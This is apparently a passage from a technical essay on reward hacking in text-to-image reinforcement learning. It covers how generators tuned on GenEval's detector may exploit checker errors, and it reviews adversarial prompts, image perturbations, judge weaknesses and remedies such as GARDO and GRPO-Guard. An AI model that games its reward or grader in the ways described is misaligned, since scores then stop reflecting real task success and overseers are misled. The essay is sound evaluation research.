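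Model judges are less reliable at counting. People scored Qwen-Image 25 points above FLUX.2-dev. Li and colleagues tested 20 combinations of judge model and instructions, and all of them shrank that gap, by 8 to 25 points. An audit also compares two generators, so a judge that is more lenient with one would distort the main result. GPT-5.5 counted clover leaflets correctly in only 60% of countable images, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 57%. Newer models may do better, and clover leaflets are harder to count than anything in GenEval.

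Question-answering judges can drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language model as judges, asking one question about the whole prompt. Each model's verdicts tracked human verdicts well for generators released before it and less well for later ones. The decline was smaller when they asked about each atom separately.

An automatic judge can still help people choose which images to check. At Hu and colleagues' error rates, about 71% of the hypothetical tuned model's passes that the judge marked wrong would actually be wrong, compared with 15% of all its passes. People could check those images first and also label a random sample of the remaining passes, so that the audit accounts for wrong images that both programs accepted.

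## Adversarial prompts and altered images

Here, an adversarial prompt is one for which a correct image differs from the kind the checker readily accepts. "A photo of a cat inside a suitcase" is adversarial because the suitcase has to hide part of the cat, and detectors often miss half-hidden objects. A generator that has learned to arrange objects will hide part of the cat, while one that has learned to keep every object in full view will put the cat next to the suitcase. "A photo of four giraffes" is not adversarial, because people and the detector would both accept four giraffes standing apart.

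A prompt can also be harder without being adversarial. "A photo of nine giraffes" asks for more animals, but the detector would still give its highest score to the picture people would judge best. If a tuned generator fails on this prompt, the failure is weak evidence about how it got its score on easier prompts.

### Prompts built from the checker's rules

GenEval's rules and its detector's known weaknesses suggest six families of adversarial prompts. The last two columns are predictions, not results.

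| Family | Example | A generator with the skill draws | A generator fitted to the checker draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required overlap | a cat inside a suitcase | a cat partly hidden by the suitcase | a cat beside the suitcase, both in full view |
| Touching objects of one kind | five stacked bowls | one stack of five | five separate bowls, or a stack with the wrong number |
| Unusual viewpoint or style | a charcoal sketch of three bicycles | three sketched bicycles | three bicycles as in a photograph |
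| Objects the detector has no label for | three lanterns | three lanterns | the wrong number, if its habits depend on particular labels |
| Negation | a bench with no bear | a bench alone | a bench and a bear |
| Fixed count, busy background | four apples on a crowded market stall | four apples among other goods | four apples on a plain surface |

Some of these examples test two things at once. Flow-GRPO's training prompts asked for at most four objects, so a generator might fail on "five stacked bowls" because of the number. Adding "five bowls" and "four stacked bowls" shows whether the number or the stacking causes the failure. Prompts with lanterns expose only habits tied to particular labels, since a generator could space lanterns as widely as zebras. Negation prompts are the weakest family because GenEval's training prompts never include negation, so a failure may only mean that the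 generator never learned it.

*Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2025) notes that GPT-4o also draws requested objects against clean backgrounds without being told to. The prompt therefore has to ask for the crowded stall, and the judges have to check that it appears.

GenEval's checker can't mark most of these images because it has no rule for "inside" and no label for lanterns. People or a question-answering judge must mark them instead, and the judge needs narrow questions. *TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vision-language model was given the whole prompt and asked for one overall mark. The prompt specified "eight bottles", and the model counted ten but still awarded 85 out of 100. The benchmark's own judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each requirement, and it answered 91% of 560 hand-labelled questions correctly.

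GenEval contains a few adversarial prompts by accident. Ye and colleagues report that its checker often rejects correct pictures for prompts such as "green hotdog", because it associates hot dogs only weakly with that colour. For "a brown orange", Zhang and Liu found that the base model and the standard Flow-GRPO model drew orange fruit and never passed, while the version trained without a KL penalty drew a dried brown slice and passed 97% of the time. That slice is arguably a correct picture, so a high score on an adversarial prompt doesn't prove that the model exploited the checker. On "a white sandwich", the version trained without the penalty passed 3% of the time, compared with 28% for the base model and 84% for the standard version.

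### Comparing drops instead of scores

Many of these prompts would also be harder for a generator that had not learned the checker. A cat inside a suitcase is a less common picture than a cat beside one, so a low score on overlap prompts does not by itself show that a model has learned the checker. The base model faces the same difficulty but was not trained on the checker, so the useful comparison is how far each model's score drops from ordinary to adversarial prompts.

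In this invented example, people judge the images of a base model and of three possible tuned versions.

| Generator | Ordinary prompts | Overlap prompts | Change | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 40% | −20 | 67% |
| Tuned A | 90% | 72% | −18 | 80% |
| Tuned B | 90% | 45% | −45 | 50% |
| Tuned C | 90% | 65% | −25 | 72% |

Tuned A falls about as far as the base model, so the harder prompts are enough to explain its drop. Tuned B falls 25 points further, which shrinks its lead over the base model from 30 points to 5. Most of its gain on ordinary prompts doesn't carry over to prompts where objects have to overlap.

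Tuned C drops five points more than the base model but keeps a larger share of its successes. The two measures disagree because a model with a higher starting score can lose more points. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) warn against ranking generators by their drops for this reason in *NegT2IBench*, a benchmark of negated prompts. C is best read as showing no clear difference from the base model. With 200 images in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the extra drop would also be about 12 points, which is small enough to detect B's problem but not C's.

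B's result would mean that it had learned one way of arranging objects, which happens to suit the detector. It would not mean that B's ordinary images were wrong, since people judged 90% of them correct. Zhang and Liu found some sign of this in Flow-GRPO. On position prompts, the average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.39 to 0.22, the largest fall for any skill. They describe the result as one stereotyped layout, although part of the fall comes from fewer failures, which tend to be more varied than successes.

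Flow-GRPO's score on T2I-CompBench++ also rose in the 3D category, which includes prompts that require objects to overlap, though by much less than in the 2D category. Training therefore doesn't seem to have made the generator worse at drawing overlapping objects.

### Same meaning, different words

Adversarial prompts usually change the wording as well as the scene, so they need a control that changes only the wording. A tuned generator may fail on "a cat inside a suitcase" only because its training included few sentences worded that way.

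In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this control on tuned generators. They used a vision-language model, Qwen-2.5-VL, to reword GenEval's prompts while keeping their meaning, and compared the scores.

| Generator | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3, untuned | 58% | 63% | +5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 92% | 81% | −11 |
| DiffusionNFT | 88% | 77% | −11 |

Flow-GRPO's lead over the untuned model shrank from 34 points to 18, which is strong evidence that part of the GenEval gain depends on the benchmark's phrasing. Flow-GRPO's higher starting score can't explain the smaller lead, because the untuned model improved while both tuned models got worse.

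Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuned models memorise superficial features of the language instead of understanding visual concepts. Their figures don't support so strong a claim, since both tuned models still scored at least 14 points above the untuned one on the reworded prompts, and Flow-GRPO kept about half of its lead.

Two details make the size of the loss uncertain. The rewording was a form of prompt enhancement, which usually adds description, so the new images may have contained more scenery for the detector to misread. Some of the lost points could then come from correct images that the checker rejected. The comparison also labels the untuned model only as "SD3", while Flow-GRPO started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the untuned model may not be Flow-GRPO's exact base model.

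Rewording the prompts hurt text rendering less. Flow-GRPO's accuracy on that task fell from 89% to 86%, while the untuned model's rose from 48% to 53%. GenEval's prompts follow six patterns, but text-rendering prompts describe varied scenes, and a generator trained on more varied sentences may depend less on any particular wording.

TIIF-Bench shows how much an untuned generator's scores can vary with wording. It has 5,000 prompts, with short and long versions that share a core meaning. For example, "The birds are more numerous than the fish" becomes a long sentence about feathers in the dawn light. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 69.5 on short prompts and 68.5 on long ones, but its scores in individual categories changed more. With the longer wording, its score for prompts that require reasoning, such as counting or negation, rose by 8 points, while its score for artistic style fell by 12. A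 ten-point change in one category is therefore weak evidence about a tuned model unless its base model was given the same test. Wei and colleagues also found that weaker generators were generally more sensitive to prompt length.

### Swapped words and minimal pairs

Rewording a prompt can keep its meaning or reverse it. "A bench left of a bear" means the same as "a bear right of a bench", but "a bear left of a bench" describes the opposite arrangement. A generator that can handle spatial relations should draw the same arrangement for the first two prompts and a different one for the third.

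Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, built a benchmark from sets of three sentences like these. Let S(T, I) be a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well image I matches sentence T, and let T′ and I′ be the reordered sentence and the image drawn from it. They measure the change as

V = |S(T, I′) − S(T, I)| + |S(T′, I′) − S(T′, I)|

and subtract V for the reordering that keeps the meaning from V for the one that reverses it. Half of each score is for the objects and half for the relation between them. With a perfect generator and judge, reversing the meaning costs each mismatched pair its half for the relation, so V is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Keeping the meaning changes nothing, and the result is 1 − 0 = 1.

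A generator that draws the same picture for all three sentences scores 0 on this measure. It could still average over 80% on ordinary matching, because the objects are always right and the relation is right for two of the three sentences. The best generators of 2024 scored only about 0.2 on this measure. Applying it to Flow-GRPO and its base model would show whether training taught the generator to follow the relation or only to separate the objects.

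Minimal pairs are prompts that differ in a single detail, such as "three giraffes" and "four giraffes". They are useful for testing counting because they can expose a consistent shift in the number of objects drawn. If a generator has learned to draw one extra animal to make up for those the detector misses, people will tend to count four giraffes in the first picture and five in the second.

*FocusDiff* (Pan, Bu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PairComp, a benchmark of such prompt pairs. A generator draws two images for each prompt in a pair, and a vision-language model rates all four. The score is the geometric mean of the ratings, which is lower when the ratings are inconsistent. If three images are perfect and one is completely wrong, the ordinary average is 75% but the geometric mean is zero.

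| Model | Counting, average | Counting, geometric mean | Position, average | Position, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 52.7 | 47.1 | 69.4 | 63.9 |
| After FocusDiff training | 71.0 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.0 |

FocusDiff first fine-tunes Janus-Pro on pairs of similar images and captions, then applies group-relative reinforcement learning. The geometric means rose by more than the ordinary averages, as would be expected if the model now follows the word that differs between paired prompts. But InternVL2.5-26B, the vision-language model that scores the benchmark, also supplied the training reward, so the gain may come from learning the checker, as with a GenEval score after GenEval training. Resolving this doubt would require scores from people or from a model not used in training.

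### Negated prompts

NegT2IBench contains 4,800 GenEval-style prompts built from 79 of the object classes in GenEval's detector. It pairs positive requests with negated ones, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The cup has to appear in both cases, because otherwise a generator could satisfy the second prompt by drawing no cup.

A different detector, RF-DETR-XL, finds the objects, and other programs check colour, material and depth. Elfatairy and colleagues tested this checker on 600 images, each labelled by three people from a pool of 36. Its agreement with the majority verdict, measured by kappa, was 0.72, compared with 0.66 between one annotator and the other two. People accepted 206 of the images. The checker passed all but 31 of those (85%) and wrongly passed 46 of the other 394 (about 12%).

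Nine of the eleven generator configurations did worse on a single negated requirement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2-klein-9B's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 29.0%, while Janus-Pro-7B's fell only from 55.2% to 54.8%. Average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for colour requirements, but only from 45.8% to 43.2% for requirements about whether objects were near or far apart. In 41.5% of all failed requirements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

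Some passes are accidental, because a generator can ignore "not" and still draw something permitted. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest a further control prompt that omits the attribute. If "a cup" produces a non-red cup as often as "a non-red cup" does, the negation has not improved the pass rate.

The eleven configurations do not include the same generator before and after reinforcement learning, so these results can't show whether GenEval training makes negation worse. A tuned model's poor negation also can't reliably be blamed on its training, since FLUX.2-klein-9B lost 44 points and nothing suggests that it was trained with GenEval's checker.

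### GenEval++ as a test of difficulty

Ye and colleagues created GenEval++ because GenEval scores were clustering near the top. Its 280 prompts mostly add one or two objects or attributes, such as asking for five hot dogs instead of four. GPT-4.1 marks each image against a checklist, and every item has to be right. Most of these prompts are harder than GenEval's but not adversarial by the definition used here.

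| Generator | GenEval | GenEval++ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 74% | −10 |
| Bagel | 82% | 37% | −45 |
| Echo-4o | 89% | 68% | −21 |

Bagel and GPT-4o were two points apart on GenEval and 37 apart on GenEval++, although neither is known to have trained on GenEval's checker.

Echo-4o is Bagel after fine-tuning on about 180,000 images from GPT-4o, with no reward from a checker. It led Bagel by 7 points on GenEval and by 31 on GenEval++, whereas Flow-GRPO's lead shrank when Wang and colleagues reworded the prompts. The contrast is only suggestive, because the same team built Echo-4o's training data and GenEval++, and deliberately included complicated combinations like the benchmark's in the training data.

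### Changing the image and keeping the prompt

A tester can slightly alter an image that the checker accepted and run the checker again. Saving the image with mild compression, shrinking it by a tenth and enlarging it again, or trimming a narrow strip from each edge should not change how many giraffes a person counts. If the checker rejects the altered image, its original acceptance was fragile.

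Cropping and resizing are especially good at isolating detector errors on position prompts. As long as both objects stay whole, a crop moves the centres of both boxes by the same amount, and resizing scales every distance and width together. If the detector still draws the same boxes around the objects, GenEval's position rule gives the same result as before, so any change in the result must come from the detector.

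Correct images will sometimes flip from pass to fail too. If an image correctly shows four giraffes and the checker detects one of them with a confidence of only 0.91, a little compression may lower that to 0.89, below the checker's threshold, and the checker will count three. Evaluators should again compare the base and tuned models. If 4% of the base model's passes flip and 12% of the tuned model's do (both figures invented), a larger share of the tuned model's passes are narrow. People should then look at the images that flipped, because an image that barely passes can still be correct.

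Changing the confidence threshold exposes a different kind of error. In the earlier example of four clear giraffes and a blurred fifth with a confidence of 0.62, compression probably wouldn't change the verdict. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 would add the fifth giraffe to the count. It would also add extra boxes on correct images, so testers need to apply the new threshold to both models and have people check the images whose count changes.

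An adversarial example is an image with small, carefully chosen pixel changes that make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker usually computes the changes from the network's gradients. Flow-GRPO has no access to those gradients and receives only a reward for each finished image, which makes a delicate pixel pattern hard to discover. Zhang and Liu's results are also evidence against such a pattern. When they generated images with the tuned model using 40 denoising steps instead of 25, which should alter the fine detail, the model's success rate changed by less than one point on a subset of 200 prompts.

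Larger habits, such as wide spacing or an empty background, would survive compression. Many wrongful passes would too, since a detector that misses a giraffe behind a tree will probably still miss it after the image is resized. If verdicts stay the same after such changes, the passes are not fragile, but the generator may still be exploiting the checker.

A second detector can catch the first detector's stable errors if it doesn't share them. The separate detector in Bhatnagar's study also accepted Flow-GRPO's correct images more readily than the base model's, which suggests that Flow-GRPO's images are clear in general rather than relying on a trick that works only on Mask2Former.

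Testers can also make edits that should change the verdict. If they mirror an accepted picture of a bench left of a bear, the bench moves to the right, so the checker should now reject it. For counting, they could copy one of four giraffes and paste it partly behind another. People would count five, so if the checker still counts four, the edit has produced a false pass. Repeating this on images from both models would show whether the checker misses an extra animal more or less often in the tuned model's scenes.

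## Changing the reward, the training or the judge

Researchers have tried to limit reward hacking by changing how training uses the reward, by adding a second reward and by replacing the judge. They usually consider a remedy successful if the images look better at a similar score, but a remedy can do that without making the score more trustworthy.

### What a KL penalty costs

A KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, so it restrains an improvement, such as moving a bench to the correct side of a bear, in the same way as an unwanted change, such as losing the background.

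In the GARDO experiments, He and colleagues reached 81% on GenEval after 2,000 steps with the penalty, compared with 94% to 95% without it.

The penalty lowers the score partly by delaying its rise. With DiffusionNFT as the training method, a penalised run scored 72% after 400 steps and 90% after 1,200. Over the same period, its human-preference rating on HPSv3 fell from 11.5 to 10.0, so some of the quality that the penalty seems to protect at a low score is lost as the score rises.

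### GARDO: penalising only suspicious images

GARDO starts from the idea that most rewards are deserved, so the penalty should apply only to images whose reward looks too high. The training program ranks the images in each batch by the main reward (GenEval's, for example) and by two auxiliary rewards, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image's suspicion value is

U = w_main − (w_aesthetic + w_ImageReward)/2

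where w is the share of the batch that the image beats on that reward. Suppose an image beats 80% of the batch on the GenEval reward but only 10% and 20% on the other two. Its value is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, which is high. The program applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest values, and it adjusts that share slightly during training.

GARDO also updates the reference model that the penalty compares the generator with. The reference starts as the base model, and GARDO replaces it with a copy of the current generator whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after 100 steps at the latest.

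To encourage diversity, the program multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the vision model DINOv3. Near-copies of a good image therefore get almost no credit. Negative advantages are unchanged, so being unusual doesn't help a bad image.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
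| None (base model) | 63% | 9.70 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Plain, no penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 81% | 10.17 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity rule | 95% | 8.61 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

(Every trained version had 2,000 steps.)

GARDO matches the score of plain training and avoids about 86% of the loss on HPSv3 that plain training causes. GARDO describes all its quality measures as unseen, but the method uses ImageReward to help decide which images to penalise, and uses DINOv3 both to reward diversity and to measure it. HPSv3 and CLIPScore are more reliable evidence because neither is used in training. The study had no human judges.

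The gain in diversity also depends on the training method. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 95% and an HPSv3 rating of 12.2, well above the base model's. Its diversity was 14.6, higher than plain DiffusionNFT's 11.8 but far below the base model's 21.8.

GARDO does less to correct the score itself. Its suspicion value can flag an ugly image that passes the checker, but an attractive picture of four clear giraffes and a blurred fifth would rank high on all three rewards. ImageReward's score depends partly on the prompt, so it may catch a few wrong images, but it isn't designed to count objects.

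Late in training, the formula also depends almost entirely on the auxiliary rewards. GenEval's reward can't exceed 1, and a tie doesn't count as a win. If 90 of 100 images in a batch earn the full reward, each of them beats only the other ten, so w_main is 0.10. The formula then penalizes the least attractive images, whether or not they deserved their reward.

Refreshing the reference also has a drawback, because once the reference model has picked up a bad habit, the penalty no longer discourages it. In the KL optimum described earlier, a reward difference of 0.25 shifts the odds towards the wrong picture by a factor of 1.28 when β is 1. If training reached that optimum four times, each time starting from a refreshed reference, the combined factor would be 1.28 to the fourth power, or about 2.7. A single run with a penalty a quarter as strong gives the same result. GARDO penalises only some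 of the images, so the calculation is not exact for it.

Some evidence suggests that GARDO preserves or improves real skill. It did better than plain training at counting ten objects, as described earlier. Training with GARDO on GenEval alone also raised accuracy at rendering legible text from 58% to 68%, compared with 60% for plain training, as measured by an OCR program that wasn't used in the training. Neither result shows how many of the images that pass GenEval are correct.

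### GRPO-Guard: making the clipping work

GRPO-Guard, by Wang and colleagues, repairs Flow-GRPO's one-sided clipping by first correcting the logarithm of the probability ratio:

log ρ_new = σ_t·√Δt·(log ρ + ‖Δμ‖²/(2σ_t²·Δt))

The added term cancels the average downward shift, so the corrected values centre on zero and reach the upper and lower limits about equally often. The factor in front reduces the differences between denoising steps. Wang and colleagues also reweight the steps so that none dominates the update. The size of the update varied about twentyfold between steps in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5-fold in GRPO-Guard.

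The table gives their average of three automatic quality measures, with the base model set to 1.00.

| Generator | GenEval, plain training | Quality, plain training | GenEval, GRPO-Guard | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 94% | 0.84 | 95% | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80% | 0.88 | 81% | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard recovered about a third of the lost quality on Stable Diffusion and all of it on FLUX, where the GenEval score was much lower. Like GARDO, it also helped with a skill outside the training. On Stable Diffusion, it rendered legible text with 71% accuracy, compared with 59% after plain training.

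People compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval runs and preferred GRPO-Guard's for image quality and overall quality. They also judged how well the images matched the prompt, but Wang and colleagues claim no clear advantage on that question. This is consistent with GRPO-Guard mainly improving how the images look.

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues compare GRPO-Guard with a KL penalty, though only for text rendering. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster and kept better image quality even with the same penalty added, so the two methods can work together.

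Neither method checks whether a reward was correct. If the detector keeps missing the blurred fifth giraffe, many small updates can still add up and make the model very likely to draw it.

### ArtifactReward: adding a second reward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to penalise the bent, duplicated and merged objects that other rewards overlook. It is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a tuned instruction. They started with an instruction that asked whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts and tested it on about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure then examined the mistakes, rewrote the instruction and kept the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones.

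The reward is the probability of the answer "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The reward is close to 1 if the model is confident that the image has no artifacts.

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of clean and distorted images, tied in two and scored the distorted image higher in 39. Counting a tie as half correct, its accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards, and 0.58 for the detector. If any of these images were also used to tune the instruction, the true accuracy would be somewhat lower.

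Hong and colleagues then added it to the rewards for Janus-Pro and tested the results on WISE, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Rewards in training | Small model, consistency with the prompt | Small model, realism | Large model, consistency with the prompt | Large model, realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.630 |
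| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.647 |

Realism rose by 0.08 to 0.15 in every case. Since GPT-4o had no part in the training, this is good evidence that ArtifactReward makes images more realistic. Consistency with the prompt rose by only 0.025 at most, and hardly at all for the large model.

Combining rewards helps only with faults that at least one of them detects. The detector gave many of the paired images equal scores, so the HPS score determined the choice between them, and it was little better than chance. Adding the two rewards together therefore did little to discourage distortion. ArtifactReward detects distortion, but it doesn't check the number of objects. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector misses a fifth, an undistorted picture of five still gets a high total.

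Adding rewards together also lets a gain on one make up for a loss on another. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, and training adds the detector's reward to ArtifactReward. A correct picture with a badly drawn leg might score 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while a clean picture of three giraffes scores 0.75 + 0.9 = 1.65, so training would favor the wrong picture. Giving the second reward less weight makes this rarer but also weakens that reward's effect. Even with small weights, extra rewards can slow progress on the main one. When He and colleagues tried a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward, text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO.

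ArtifactReward might still prevent some false passes. For example, it should lower the score of a picture in which two bears share one outline. Someone would need to count objects in images from both versions to find out how often this happens.

### Soft-TIFA: one question per atom

Replacing the judge addresses the detector's errors more directly. Soft-TIFA, the scorer Kamath and colleagues built for GenEval 2, prompts Qwen3-VL-8B with one question per atom. It uses the probability of the right answer, so an uncertain answer earns partial credit.

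Take the three-atom prompt "three pink pigs" and a picture of four pink pigs. With invented probabilities, the judge might respond like this:

| Question | Right answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Are there any pigs in the image? | yes | 0.98 |
| What colour are the pigs? | pink | 0.95 |
| How many pigs are in the image? | three | 0.10 |

The ordinary average is (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.10)/3 = 0.68, which estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10)^(1/3) = 0.45, which is lower because one low probability reduces the whole product. It therefore comes closer to measuring whether the image satisfies the complete prompt. If the picture had three pigs and the last probability were 0.90, both averages would be 0.94.

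Soft-TIFA's geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5% against human labels, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen wrong one 94.5% of the time. The ordinary average reached 93.0%, and VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4%.

A judge with a high AUROC ranks images well, but its scores can still be too high. The picture of four pigs is wrong, yet it scores 0.45. A wrong picture with ten atoms, one at 0.10 and nine at 0.98, would score 0.78. This helps explain why Soft-TIFA gives generators higher scores for whole prompts than people do.

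The AUROC also comes from eight generators not known to have trained on Soft-TIFA. Many of their wrong images are from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, which failed more than 95% of the prompts, often badly. A generator trained on the judge might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be much harder for the judge to detect.

A question-answering judge has different weaknesses from a detector. A number written into the picture fooled LLaVA, but nobody appears to have tested whether it can also fool Soft-TIFA.

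### Training on questions, testing with a detector

One way to use such a judge is to train on its answers and test with a different checker. In *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.6's answers to questions about each object, count, attribute and relation. The reward did not use GenEval's detector, and the model's GenEval score rose from 42% to 54%.

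This rise is much smaller than Flow-GRPO's and starts from a weaker generator, but it is easier to interpret because training never rewarded the generator for exploiting the detector's mistakes. The gain depended heavily on the quality of the reward. When InstructBLIP answered the questions instead, the GenEval score stayed at 42%.

In longer runs, the GenEval score eventually declined. A separate checker can detect this even if the training reward keeps rising.

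### CAST: the new judge becomes a reward

GenEval 2 now has the same problem as GenEval. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, September 2026) trained two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, on Soft-TIFA's questions. The same frozen copy of Qwen3-VL-8B supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

They chose this reward partly because human-preference scores hardly vary between images from strong generators. Across 307,772 images, PickScore averaged about 0.9 for each of the four generators. Given two images for the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2 agreed on the better one only 53% to 57% of the time, barely above chance.

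CAST keeps the atoms separate during training. For each prompt, it draws 16 images and calculates an advantage for every atom, so an image can get credit for the right colour and a penalty for the wrong count. It then directs each advantage to the relevant region of the image using the judge's attention, which shows which parts of the image the judge links to which words. It adds randomness only in the early denoising steps, when the layout takes shape.

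| Measure | FLUX.2-dev, before | Flow-GRPO | CAST | Qwen-Image-2512, before | Flow-GRPO | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2, overall | 83.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| GenEval 2, counting | 66.2 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| GenEval 2, position | 73.3 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Bench, general quality | 52.8 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 51.3 |

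(The Flow-GRPO versions trained on the average of the same atom scores.)

The overall score appears to be the ordinary average over atoms. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Kamath and colleagues reported an ordinary average of 82.8 but a geometric mean of 44.6. FLUX.2-dev's 86.0 therefore doesn't mean that it gets 86% of whole prompts right.

Yu and Lu kept the test prompts out of training and chose settings on a separate set of 256 prompts. They repeated the tests with four sets of random seeds, and the overall gain of 2.8 points on each generator was far larger than the variation between seed sets. As a control, they matched each atom's advantage with the wrong region. FLUX.2-dev then scored 85.0 instead of 86.0, so directing the reward to the right region seems to help.

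None of this shows whether the images got better or only score higher with Qwen3-VL. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistakes on them, and Yu and Lu report no human ratings. The Qwen-Image-Bench results are useful evidence that general quality did not suffer, but that benchmark does not recount the objects.

Yu and Lu also report that, on 50 hard prompts, CAST's gain was 1.9 times Flow-GRPO's on FLUX.2-dev and 3.1 times on Qwen-Image-2512. They used the same judge to pick these prompts, favouring those where its scores for the base model's images varied most. Some of that variation may come from uncertainty in the judge's scoring, so scoring errors could be more common in this subset than in the full benchmark.

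I doubt that exploiting the judge's errors explains much of the gain here. The whole run used 2,048 images, fewer than two rounds of the released Flow-GRPO configuration, and the scores rose only slightly. A longer run would give the generator more chance to learn those errors. *Flow-DPPO* has also trained on GenEval 2, so a high score there may now come from a generator trained on the benchmark's judge.

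### What to report

A paper should describe its reward precisely enough for readers to compare it with the test. For GenEval, it should specify whether training used the official rule or the stricter one with partial credit. For a question-answering judge, it should give the model's version and the questions. It should also list any measures that influence training indirectly, as ImageReward does in GARDO, so that readers don't mistake them for independent evidence.

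At least one checker should stay out of both training and model selection. A team that stops training when the GenEval score peaks, or tries four rewards and keeps the one with the best GenEval score, has used GenEval's checker to choose its model, even if it never trained on that checker. The team can instead make these choices using the training judge's scores on a separate set of prompts, and save the held-out checker for the final test. The held-out checker should preferably be a different kind from the training judge, such as a question-answering judge for a generator trained on a detector, so that the two share fewer errors. The paper should report the held-out checker's results for both the base and tuned models, task by task.

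Finally, researchers should publish the images from both models, with the prompts, random seeds and individual verdicts. For a standard GenEval run, that is 2,212 images per model. Others could then count the giraffes or rescore the images with a better judge. Releasing the model's weights also helps, since Zhang and Liu could study Flow-GRPO only because its model was public. But companies often keep weights private or withdraw old models, while published images would remain available for the repeated audits that Kamath and colleagues recommend.
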